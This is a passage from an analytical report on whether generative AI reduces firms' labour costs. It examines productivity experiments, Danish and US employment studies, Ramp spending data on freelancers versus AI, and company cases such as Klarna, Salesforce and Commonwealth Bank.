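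*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes such losses in a theoretical model of how firms assign tasks. The model adds the risk of unreliable work, regulatory breaches and reputational damage to the cost of AI, and the risk of mistakes, absence and resignations to the cost of employees. A firm should then use whichever is cheaper. The paper has no data on the size of these risks, but it is right to include people's mistakes in the comparison.

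Fixed costs return when a firm wants more than a chatbot. An agent that posts invoices by itself needs access to the firm's accounts, limits on what it may do and somebody to maintain the connection. If this takes the small team of engineers that Svanberg and colleagues describe, it costs about $160,000 a year over five years. At a saving of $27.50 a task, the 80% case above, the firm needs nearly 6,000 such tasks a year to break even, which is the work of four or five full-time employees. Most small firms have far less of any single task, so they will probably have to wait for their software suppliers to build the connection and spread the cost across customers.

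### Why AI bills have exceeded budgets

Large companies ran out of money for AI in 2026, even though individual tasks can cost a few dollars or less. Uber spent its entire budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI (Fortune, 2026). Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect this use with more useful features for customers. The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). By August it had also reduced the price it paid per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers charge, according to Rogelberg's *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (2026).

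Other firms besides Uber have found AI expensive. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites an estimate by the finance company Ramp that the firms that rely most on AI spend about $7,500 per employee on it each month, or $90,000 a year. A typical bookkeeping clerk is paid about $51,000 a year. An Nvidia executive said that AI cost more than the salaries of his research team. *企业AI账单失控* ("Corporate AI bills out of control"), by Zhao Ying, reports that Walmart also restricted its employees' use of AI. It describes a report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that some firms had cut costs by 10% to 20% but that many had increased their spending on AI before such savings arrived.

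The bills in these reports are large because the firms use so much AI, so they do not show that AI costs more than a worker for the same task. At GPT-6 Astra's average price, $7,500 would pay for more than 3,000 of the physics calculations. A leaderboard that rewards use also gives employees a reason to run tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. Those tasks may still be worth something, but they do not save the firm any wages.

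Capelouto (2026) reports in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* that by October firms had moved from asking whether AI works to asking whether they could sustain the spending. A limit like Uber's makes it easier to compare AI costs with pay. If a programmer costs a firm $15,000 a month and uses the full $1,500 allowed for one tool, the firm needs about 10% more useful work from that programmer to break even.

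## How much working time does AI save, and does the firm save money as a result?

The 27% labour-cost saving in Acemoglu's forecast comes from two experiments, one in professional writing and one in customer support, that used AI tools now more than three years old. Both found that people worked faster with AI, but neither recorded an employer's wage bill, so they don't show that firms paid for fewer hours.

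### The experiments behind the 27%

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) paid 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to do two short writing tasks online, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had a similar interruption. On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%. Graders who did not know which group had written a text also gave the ChatGPT group 18% higher marks.

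The participants with ChatGPT did little of the writing themselves. A third submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and those who edited it spent only about three minutes on it after pasting it in. Their work earned no better marks than ChatGPT's raw output. This use of ChatGPT is closer to automation than to task complementarity. Noy and Zhang expect smaller savings in real jobs, because their tasks required clear, generic prose but not exact facts or knowledge of a particular firm. Participants also earned bonuses for good texts and had good reason to finish quickly.

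In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large American software company, most of them from the Philippines. An AI assistant suggested replies during each chat, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so it introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who did not.

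Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their chat quality fell a little. Acemoglu's average uses the 14% figure from the 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 15% when they published the article in 2025.

Acemoglu left a third experiment out of his main estimate. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server. Those given GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161 minutes, a saving of 55.8%. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The programmers earned between $20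 and $160 depending on their speed. Automatic tests checked that each program worked, but nobody assessed the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

### Time per task and tasks per hour

Noy and Zhang measured how much less time a task took, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many more issues an agent resolved in an hour. These are different quantities. If output per hour rises by a proportion g, then

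fall in time per unit = g / (1 + g)

For example, agents who used to resolve 100 issues now resolve 114 in the same time. Each issue takes 100/114 as long as before, which is a reduction of 12.3%, not 14%.

| Experiment | Less time per unit | More output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | **40%** | 67% |
| Customer support, 2023 version | 12.3% | **14%** |
| Customer support, published in 2025 | 13.0% | **15%** |
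| Programming | **55.8%** | 126% |

The researchers reported the figures in bold. Averaging 40% with 12.3% gives a labour-cost saving of 26.1% instead of 27%, and lowers Acemoglu's predicted gain in total factor productivity from 0.66% to 0.64%. With the published support figure, it is 0.65%. Mistaking a gain in output per hour for an equal saving in time makes little difference here, but it would matter for larger gains, since an AI that doubles output per hour saves only half the time.

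A bigger weakness is that the 27% weights a half-hour online exercise and months of work by thousands of employees equally. If only the 12.3% from customer support were used, the predicted gain would fall to 0.30%.

Converting time into cost also requires assuming that hourly pay stays the same. At the software company, agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. If bonuses are 30% of pay and rise by 15% when agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, hourly pay rises by 4.5%, and the labour cost of each issue falls by 9% instead of 13%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell how the company and its agents divided the gain.

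### What newer trials found

#### Customer support

In a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, AI saved much less time. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support agents who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The assistant shortened chats by 1.1% on average. Agents used its suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats, and the researchers estimate that using them shortened a chat by 4.1%.

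The saving was small because the assistant mainly helped with a small part of the work. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. AI shortened this step by 27.6%, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, but that saved only ten seconds, or about 2% of the chat. The rest of the 4.1% saving came from agents replying faster later in the conversation.

Customers gave slightly better ratings to agents with the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The best agents' ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. A firm that measured only chat length would miss the cost of these repeat contacts.

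#### Software

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that every study that extended Peng and colleagues' experiment to a broader group found a smaller gain. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) found that developers with AI were about 21% faster in a company trial. If "faster" means more work per hour, they needed about 17% less time for the same work.

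METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI could even slow programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to do 246 tasks in total on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and even afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

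METR repeated the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. Both probably understate the time saved, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may save the most time on those tasks. The first trial is therefore poor evidence about current tools, although it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. The programmers in Peng and colleagues' experiment underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average.

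#### Office work

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave randomly chosen office workers at 66 firms an AI tool for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did, so employers may have gained little from those two hours.

Surveys cover many more kinds of work, but they rely on people's own estimates. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third of workers said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but this group accounted for over half of the hours saved.

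These answers imply an average saving of at least 58 minutes a week across all workers, including those who never use AI. That is 2.4% of a 40-hour week, twice the 1.2% of labour that Acemoglu's inputs imply for a whole decade. People may well overestimate the time they save, as METR's developers did. But even if the true saving is only half what they report, it already matches Acemoglu's figure, with years of the decade left.

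The 27% figure seems too high for the assistants of 2020 to 2024 in ordinary work, and it is probably too low for tasks that AI can now do from start to finish, like the physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved for a few dollars each. Forecasters still use similar figures. According to *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes savings of 25% from current tools, rising to perhaps 40%.

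### From saved minutes to saved wages

Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year each, for an annual wage bill of $5 million. AI saves 27% of the time on some of their tasks. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Saving as a share of the wage bill | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| These tasks fill part of the week | 30% of working time | 8.1% | $405,000 |
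| Only some clerks use AI | 50 of the 100 | 4.1% | $202,500 |
| The firm needs more checking | A quarter of the saved time | 3.0% | $151,900 |
| The firm leaves a post vacant | 1 post | 1.0% | $50,000 |
| The firm pays for the AI | $30 a month for each user | 0.6% | $32,000 |

The first three rows show the value of the time that AI frees, while only the last two show money that the firm keeps. A 27% saving on a task shrinks to 0.6% of the wage bill, even though the AI works as well as it did in the experiments.

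Uneven use accounts for part of the loss. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but fewer than half of workers use it in most of those occupations and tasks. People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use it.

The allowance for checking is needed even though the times measured in the experiments included any checking people did, because Noy and Zhang's participants had almost no facts to check. A firm that sends a report to a client usually needs someone to confirm the figures, and that person may be a manager who costs more per hour than the clerk who saved the time.

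By the third row, AI has freed as much time as three full-time clerks work. The firm cannot simply do without three people, because the time is spread across 50 users at about two and a half hours a week each. It first has to move work between clerks until one has none left. In the example it manages this once, when somebody resigns.

The remaining time still has value if the clerks use it well. They might serve more clients, which would raise the firm's sales, or answer letters that used to wait for a week. If the business is growing, the firm may also avoid hiring people it would otherwise have needed. This saves money, but the saving is hard to find in the accounts because the wage bill does not fall.

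### Why these trials cannot show displacement

Researchers who run an experiment set the number of participants and measure how much each one does, so they cannot observe an employer deciding that it needs fewer people. If 100 support agents each resolve 15% more issues, the company can resolve 15% more in total or keep the total the same with 87 agents, and the gain per agent is the same in both cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show what happened to wages or to the company's overall demand for labour.

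Longer trials might show an effect on hiring, but companies have little reason to wait. Alibaba gave its assistant to all agents the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group for measuring any later effect.

How quickly a firm can cut posts depends partly on how often people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of support agents leave each year. At that rate, a company could go from 100 agents to 87 in less than three months without dismissing anyone. A firm whose staff rarely leave would have to dismiss people or wait years to make the same cut.

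Fewer resignations can save money too. By the same estimates, replacing an agent costs $10,000 to $20,000, and newer agents at the software company were less likely to leave once they had the assistant. If AI prevented six departures a year among 100 agents, the company would save $60,000 to $120,000, even if nobody worked any faster.

### Denmark: saved time but unchanged wage bills

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where AI chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, clerical work, software development and teaching. They reported that chatbots saved them 3% of their time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects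 larger than 1%.

A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows pay and hours up to December 2024 and rules out effects above 2%. It also reports how users spent the time they saved, with more than one answer allowed. 85% said they had moved some of it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure.

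AI also created new work. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Reviewing AI output and making sure people used it properly made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. If a school pays teachers for time spent detecting homework written by AI, its labour costs rise with no saving to offset the increase.

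Humlum and Vestergaard measured effects on pay by comparing AI users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement, but this gap existed before ChatGPT's release. It did not change afterwards, even for people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

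Total hours and wage bills also stayed flat at workplaces that encouraged AI, compared with those that did not. Employment of young workers fell in several of the occupations, but no faster at the workplaces that encouraged AI. Users became more likely to switch occupations, which was the one clear change in the records. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other Danish workers, but too few switched to raise the average.

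These results make a large fall in wage bills very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a small one. Where employers encouraged AI but did nothing else to promote it, 76% of workers had used a chatbot, compared with 41% where employers did nothing at all. If each user saved 3% of their time, the two kinds of workplace would differ by about 1% of working hours. The comparison can only rule out effects above 2%, so it could have missed this difference even if firms had turned all of the saved time into fewer paid hours.

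The workers' own answers are therefore better evidence that firms had not cut hours, since most users said they spent the saved time on other work. The records also end only two years after ChatGPT appeared, so employers had had little time to reorganise jobs or decide which vacancies to leave unfilled.

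## Do firms replace spending on labour with spending on AI?

An employee who saves two hours a week with AI usually earns the same salary, so the firm's spending on labour does not change. Clients pay freelancers by the task, however, so a client who can get a good enough translation of a contract from AI does not pay a translator. Websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where firms find freelancers, are therefore one of the first places where spending on labour should fall when AI makes a task cheaper.

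### Payments to freelancers and to AI companies

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, compares firms' spending on labour with their spending on AI. The data cover mid-2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and come from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for thousands of firms. Stevens counts payments to seven freelance platforms as spending on labour, and payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as spending on AI.

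Freelance platforms' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used a freelance platform in spring 2022 paid nothing to any such platform three years later.

These totals cannot show whether the firms that gave up freelancers are the ones that bought AI. To find out, Stevens took firms that were using freelancers in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT, and sorted them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms. Firms that relied heavily on freelancers had the most to gain from AI, so they should have switched sooner. The model is

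share of spending = firm's usual share + change common to all firms + δ × exposure

where exposure is the firm's group. Stevens estimates δ for each quarter, once for freelancers' share of spending and once for AI's. It measures how much further a group's share has moved since early 2022 than the share in the least exposed group. Dividing one δ by the other gives the extra spending on AI for each $1 less spent on freelancers.

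| Freelancers' share of spending, spring 2022 | Change in freelancers' share | Change in AI's share | Extra AI spending per $1 less on freelancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | −15 points | +0.8 points | $0.03 |
| 50% to 75% | −2 points | about +0.6 points (implied by the ratio) | $0.30 |

The changes run to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens also calls the groups quartiles, which would normally each contain a quarter of the firms, so the boundaries between them are not quite clear.

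The figures for the top group are not fully consistent. Spending 3 cents on AI per dollar of freelance spending replaced would be a saving of 33 times, but Stevens puts it at 20 to 25 times. The changes in the table give 0.8/15, or about 5 cents, a saving of 19 times. The 3-cent figure comes from a simulation that re-estimates the ratio 500 times on resampled data, which may explain some of the difference.

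The saving would be about 95% or more whether the figure is 3 or 5 cents, so the difference between 3 and 30 cents matters more. Stevens thinks the figure is probably between those two, although the result for the second group is statistically significant only in the last quarter. Even at 30 cents, the saving would be 70%, far above the 27% in Acemoglu's forecast.

### Does three cents of AI do a dollar's worth of work?

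The ratio compares the change in firms' spending on AI with the change in their spending on freelancers. It doesn't show that $3 of AI can do $100 of freelance work, because firms may have stopped paying freelancers for reasons other than AI.

The table itself suggests that they did. Freelancers' share fell more than seven times as far in the top group as in the next one, yet AI's share rose by a similar amount in both. If both groups had been replacing freelancers with AI at the same price, the top group's AI spending should have risen about seven times as much too. Stevens suggests that firms with more freelance work may get more out of AI, perhaps by spreading the cost of learning to use it. That could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in price. More likely, much of the top group's freelance spending would have disappeared anyway, which makes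 AI look cheaper than it is.

Freelancers' share in the top group was higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so it may have been falling before ChatGPT existed. Stevens acknowledges this, but replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted. But the way the groups were formed could also produce a lasting fall. For example, a young firm that hired freelancers to build its website in spring 2022 would land in the top group because of that one project, and its freelance spending would drop for good when the site was finished.

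A firm's freelance share can also fall even if the firm doesn't cut what it pays freelancers. If it spends $8,000 a month on them while its total spending grows from $10,000 to $20,000, the share drops from 80% to 40%. Total payments to the platforms did shrink, but only from around the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the spending on AI is missing from the other side of the ratio. Stevens leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft because their AI products are hard to separate from their other products. The method also subtracts whatever the least exposed firms spent on AI, even though a firm may use the same ordinary subscription to replace a freelancer.

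The largest cost missing from the payment records may be the time of the firm's own staff. Suppose a freelancer charged $100 for a product description, and an employee who costs $45 an hour now writes it in 40 minutes with $3 worth of AI. The records would show a saving of $97. But the employee's time costs $30, so the firm saves at most $67, and less if the employee had more valuable work to do. Stevens notes that the data also omit the cost of computing infrastructure and extra engineers to build and maintain AI systems.

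Stevens is director of applied sciences at Ramp, which owns the data. That affiliation is no reason to dismiss the results, and few researchers elsewhere can see what the same firm spends on both labour and AI. But outsiders cannot easily rerun the analysis to check which of the stated savings is right.

Most firms spend so little on freelancers that even a very large saving on them would not lower total costs by much. If AI had replaced every freelancer in the data at 3 cents per dollar of freelance spending, the firms would have saved 0.64% of their spending through Ramp. In fact, AI spending rose by 2.85 percentage points as a share of that total while freelance spending fell by only 0.52, so the two combined grew from 0.66% to 2.99%. Any return on most of this AI spending must therefore come from something other than savings on freelancers.

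### Which freelancers lost work?

Research on the freelance platforms gives better grounds than Ramp's records for thinking that AI caused at least part of the fall, because it shows what kind of work the freelancers did. In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023), Qiao and colleagues compared freelancers' work before and after the release of ChatGPT. Translators did less work and earned less, while web developers did more and earned more. A general decline in freelancing would not explain this difference.

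*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found that demand fell substantially for the kinds of freelance work most exposed to ChatGPT. Its method relies on ChatGPT's sudden release on 30 November 2022, which gave clients and freelancers little chance to prepare. According to research that Stevens cites, demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills that complement AI, such as developing chatbots, held steady or grew.

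Freelancers' share of spending in Ramp's data fell by almost 80%, well beyond this range, even though the data include all kinds of freelance work. AI has improved since the earlier research, which may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably due to firms growing, finishing their projects or hiring people directly.

The web developers' gains look like the productivity effect, with cheaper websites attracting new clients. But these gains may not last. Qiao and colleagues found that in some markets freelancers' work grew after the first version of ChatGPT was released and shrank after the more capable GPT-4 was released. A firm that pays people more this year because AI makes them productive may therefore stop paying them once AI can do the whole task.

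Competition from AI can also lower labour costs without automating anything, because a client may pay a translator less when ChatGPT is the alternative. In a research review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the number of freelancers in writing and translation shrank after ChatGPT, but that the number of jobs shrank faster. That left fewer jobs per freelancer, which should push down rates. They also report similar losses in design and illustration after the release of AI image generators, and signs that clients now ask for more complex work.

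### Companies that said AI had replaced staff

Firms can stop using a freelancer immediately, but replacing employees with AI takes longer and is harder to see in payment records. Some companies have announced that they made this replacement, but executives choose which figures to release, and a company whose AI project failed has little reason to publicize it. These announcements are therefore more useful when they can be checked against later results or statements, as they can for three companies that used AI in customer support.

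#### Klarna

In 2024 the payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time support agents. Its workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, according to Finextra, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reduce it to 2,000. Klarna stopped hiring and let people leave rather than dismissing them. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski had said the total wage bill was shrinking and had promised employees part of the gains through faster pay rises.

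Klarna's results support the claim that its labour costs fell relative to its revenue. Klarna reports that between the last quarters of 2022 and 2025, its revenue grew by 104%, its headcount fell by 49% and its operating expenses fell by 8%. With about half as many employees, Klarna must have spent less on wages unless average pay nearly doubled. Even if pay had doubled, Klarna would have spent half as much on employees per dollar of revenue.

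It is less certain how much AI contributed to these changes. Klarna's comparison starts more than a year before it announced what the assistant could do. Headcount also fell by 1,200, from 5,000 to 3,800, which is more than the 700 jobs the assistant supposedly covered, although Klarna was using AI for other work too. A payments company does not need to double its staff to process twice as many payments, so a hiring freeze during rapid growth would have raised revenue per employee even without AI.

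Having fewer employees was not enough to make Klarna profitable. It lost $273 million in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Hits First $1 Billion Revenue Quarter as Banking Users Double*. In the third quarter of 2026, its net loss narrowed, revenue was 12% higher than a year earlier, and its adjusted operating result was positive. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributes the improvement to higher payment volume and slower growth in transaction costs.

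By 2025 Klarna was hiring support staff again. Gizmodo reported that Siemiatkowski said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Some of the apparent saving had come from worse customer service, which doesn't show up in a wage bill.

Klarna kept using its AI assistant, though. By early 2026 it estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. It was also testing a system in which people log in to answer customers when demand is high. These workers would cost less than permanent staff when demand is low, so Klarna might keep much of the saving while offering more human support.

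#### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of Agentforce, its own AI agents. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* described this as a cut, but many of the 4,000 may have stayed at the company.

Salesforce (2026) said in April that it had moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business and had not filled other posts when they became vacant. One engineer now persuades customers to renew their contracts. Her salary no longer counts as a cost of support, but Salesforce still pays it. The wage bill therefore falls by less than the cost of support, unless she fills a post that the company would otherwise have hired someone to fill.

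The consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *AI's next act*, put Salesforce's saving on support at $100 million a year, or only $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs. Some of these jobs were probably in countries with lower pay, and the saving may be net of what the AI costs, but the low figure is also consistent with many of the 4,000 people having moved to other work. Salesforce had about 76,400 employees at the start of 2025, so the saving is roughly $1,300 per employee. If the average employee costs the company $130,000 a year, that is 1% of the wage bill.

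Ferrazzi and Smith also report that support cases fell by 8%, or more than 170,000, even though Salesforce had more customers. Salesforce says Agentforce resolved 63% of its first 2.6 million conversations, or about 1.6 million, which is more than nine times the fall in cases. Customer growth explains some of the difference, because without AI the number of cases would have risen. But many customers were probably asking the AI questions they would once have looked up themselves. A company that counts each resolved conversation as work taken from an employee will overstate its savings.

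Salesforce also has a reason to present these results favourably, because it sells Agentforce to other companies. In June 2026 it announced that it would buy Fin, another maker of AI support agents, for about $3.6 billion. *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company laid off more staff that month, including people who worked on Agentforce. None of these accounts reports that Salesforce has rehired the support staff it lost.

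#### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs, after introducing an AI "voice bot" to sort incoming calls. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

Even if this figure was right, it seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week are 333 hours of work, enough for about nine full-time employees. The calls would have had to last around 50 minutes each to occupy all 45.

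The Finance Sector Union denied that calls had fallen. According to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, its members said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. If so, the bank was paying for both the bot and the extra hours.

The union took the matter to the workplace tribunal, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank admitted its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank reversed the decision within weeks and let staff choose to stay in their jobs, move to others or leave voluntarily, although some headlines said it had rehired them.

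The bank has since made much larger cuts. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that, by the union's count, the bank had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year by September 2026, many of them in technology. The bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. It also announced a A$90 million programme to train staff to work with AI, which should be counted against any savings from AI.

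It is hard to tell how many of these jobs AI replaced. The bank referred only to changes in "customer needs, technology and how we work". The union accused it of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks in November to answer questions about job cuts, and that its chair, Ed Husic, said the banks were sending the work abroad. Moving a job to India also lowers a bank's labour costs, but a lower-paid worker still does the task, so it has not passed from labour to capital.

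## Do employment and pay fall at firms that adopt AI?

Payroll records and large surveys give a fairer picture of what happens after firms adopt AI than company announcements do, because they include firms that announce nothing about it. Two such studies reached opposite results in 2026. In Denmark, firms that adopted AI in 2023 had 11% fewer employees by late 2025 than expected from their earlier growth. In the United States, headcount at the firms that spent most on AI per employee rose by about 10% relative to similar firms.

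### Denmark: less hiring at small firms

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combine an official yearly survey of firms' AI use with an official monthly register of every wage payment in the country. They identify the firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and count their employees in every month afterwards. *Prompting Change* (2026), an earlier presentation of the work, describes a sample of about 4,500 firms with almost 750,000 workers.

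Firms that adopted AI were larger and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI, so comparing their headcounts directly with other firms' would be misleading. The researchers extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its later employment departed from that trend. They then compared these departures between adopters and firms that reported no AI use, within the same industry and month. Adopters' employment fell further below trend than non-adopters', with a gap of 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025.

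The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, although they too moved it away from exposed occupations. The small firms hired fewer people, especially young graduates, but did not dismiss more than before. Hourly wages did not change.

When Bonin and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same firms' annual accounts, the range of plausible effects ran from −8% to +5%. A researcher with only these accounts would have reported no significant effect, even though a fall of 6% is well within that range.

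Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and it probably caused only part of it. Employment was about 25% below trend in exposed occupations, but it was also 7% below trend in other occupations. If these figures average to the overall 11%, exposed occupations made up a little over a fifth of jobs, and about half of the shortfall was in work that AI is less able to do. A firm that automates some tasks normally needs at least as many people for the rest, so something other than AI was probably also keeping employment down at these firms.

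The size of the gap is also hard to explain by the time AI saved. The Danish workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey reported saving only 3% of their working time, so even if firms had left posts unfilled to match all the hours saved, employment would have fallen by 3%, not 11%. AI had improved by late 2025, but about half of the adopters said it had not yet been profitable. Weak business may have led some firms both to freeze hiring and to try AI.

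Bonin and colleagues' gap was already close to 6% by the end of 2024, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects above 2% at Danish workplaces by that date. The results may differ partly because the central bank's survey counts any firm that uses AI, not just those that encourage chatbot use. The two studies also adjust for earlier growth in different ways, which can greatly affect the estimates.

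AI has had little visible effect on total Danish employment so far. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark", but that people who might have joined firms adopting AI seemed to have found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Industries with more exposure to AI lost employment, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adopters falling behind other firms in their industry. The rest arose because these industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

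### The United States: growth at the heaviest spenders

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) observe what firms pay for AI instead of asking them whether they use it. Their payment data come from Ramp, the company whose records Stevens used to study freelancers. They link these payments to headcounts from Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 US firms up to February 2026.

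A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. Heavy spenders are the third of adopters with the highest early spending per employee, based on headcount just before adoption. The rest are light spenders.

| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
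| AI spending per employee per month | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Average salary | $94,000 | $104,000 | $126,000 |
| Change in headcount over the two years after adoption | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

The last row compares each group with firms that would later spend similar amounts but had not yet adopted AI. Entry-level employment at heavy spenders rose by 12%, slightly more than total employment did. Heavy spenders also had more staff in sales, administration, engineering and customer service, including some of the functions most exposed to AI.

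The effect grows too fast for AI to plausibly be its main cause. The 10.2% is an average over the two years, but the estimate for the 24th month alone is 57%, with a wide margin of error. The average heavy spender had 27 employees and initially spent about $900 a month on AI. A 57% rise means about 15 extra people, who would cost $1.9 million a year at the average salary. It seems much more likely that many of these firms had raised money or won customers, and spent the money on both AI and staff. About a third of all adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of other firms.

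The definition of a heavy spender may add to the problem. The researchers divide AI spending in the first three months by headcount before adoption. If a firm of 10 people hires five more during those months and buys everyone a subscription, its spending per original employee rises by half. So firms that happen to be growing when they adopt AI are more likely to count as heavy spenders. The comparison firms will also become heavy spenders, but their growth spurt may not have happened yet.

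Kharazian and colleagues check whether adopters and comparison firms were growing alike before adoption. For heavy spenders, the difference was statistically significant in three of the eleven earlier months they tested. Their most convincing result is for the information sector, which includes software and media, where there were no such differences before adoption and headcount rose by 13% afterwards. No other sector shows a statistically significant gain.

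The paper concludes that its results counter predictions of broad job loss, but the heavy spenders employed too few people to support this. They had only about 5% of adopters' workers, so a 10.2% rise in their employment is roughly 4,500 jobs. A 0.6% fall at the light spenders would cancel that gain, and the estimate for light spenders is consistent with any change between a 4% loss and a 2% gain.

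### Why the two studies disagree

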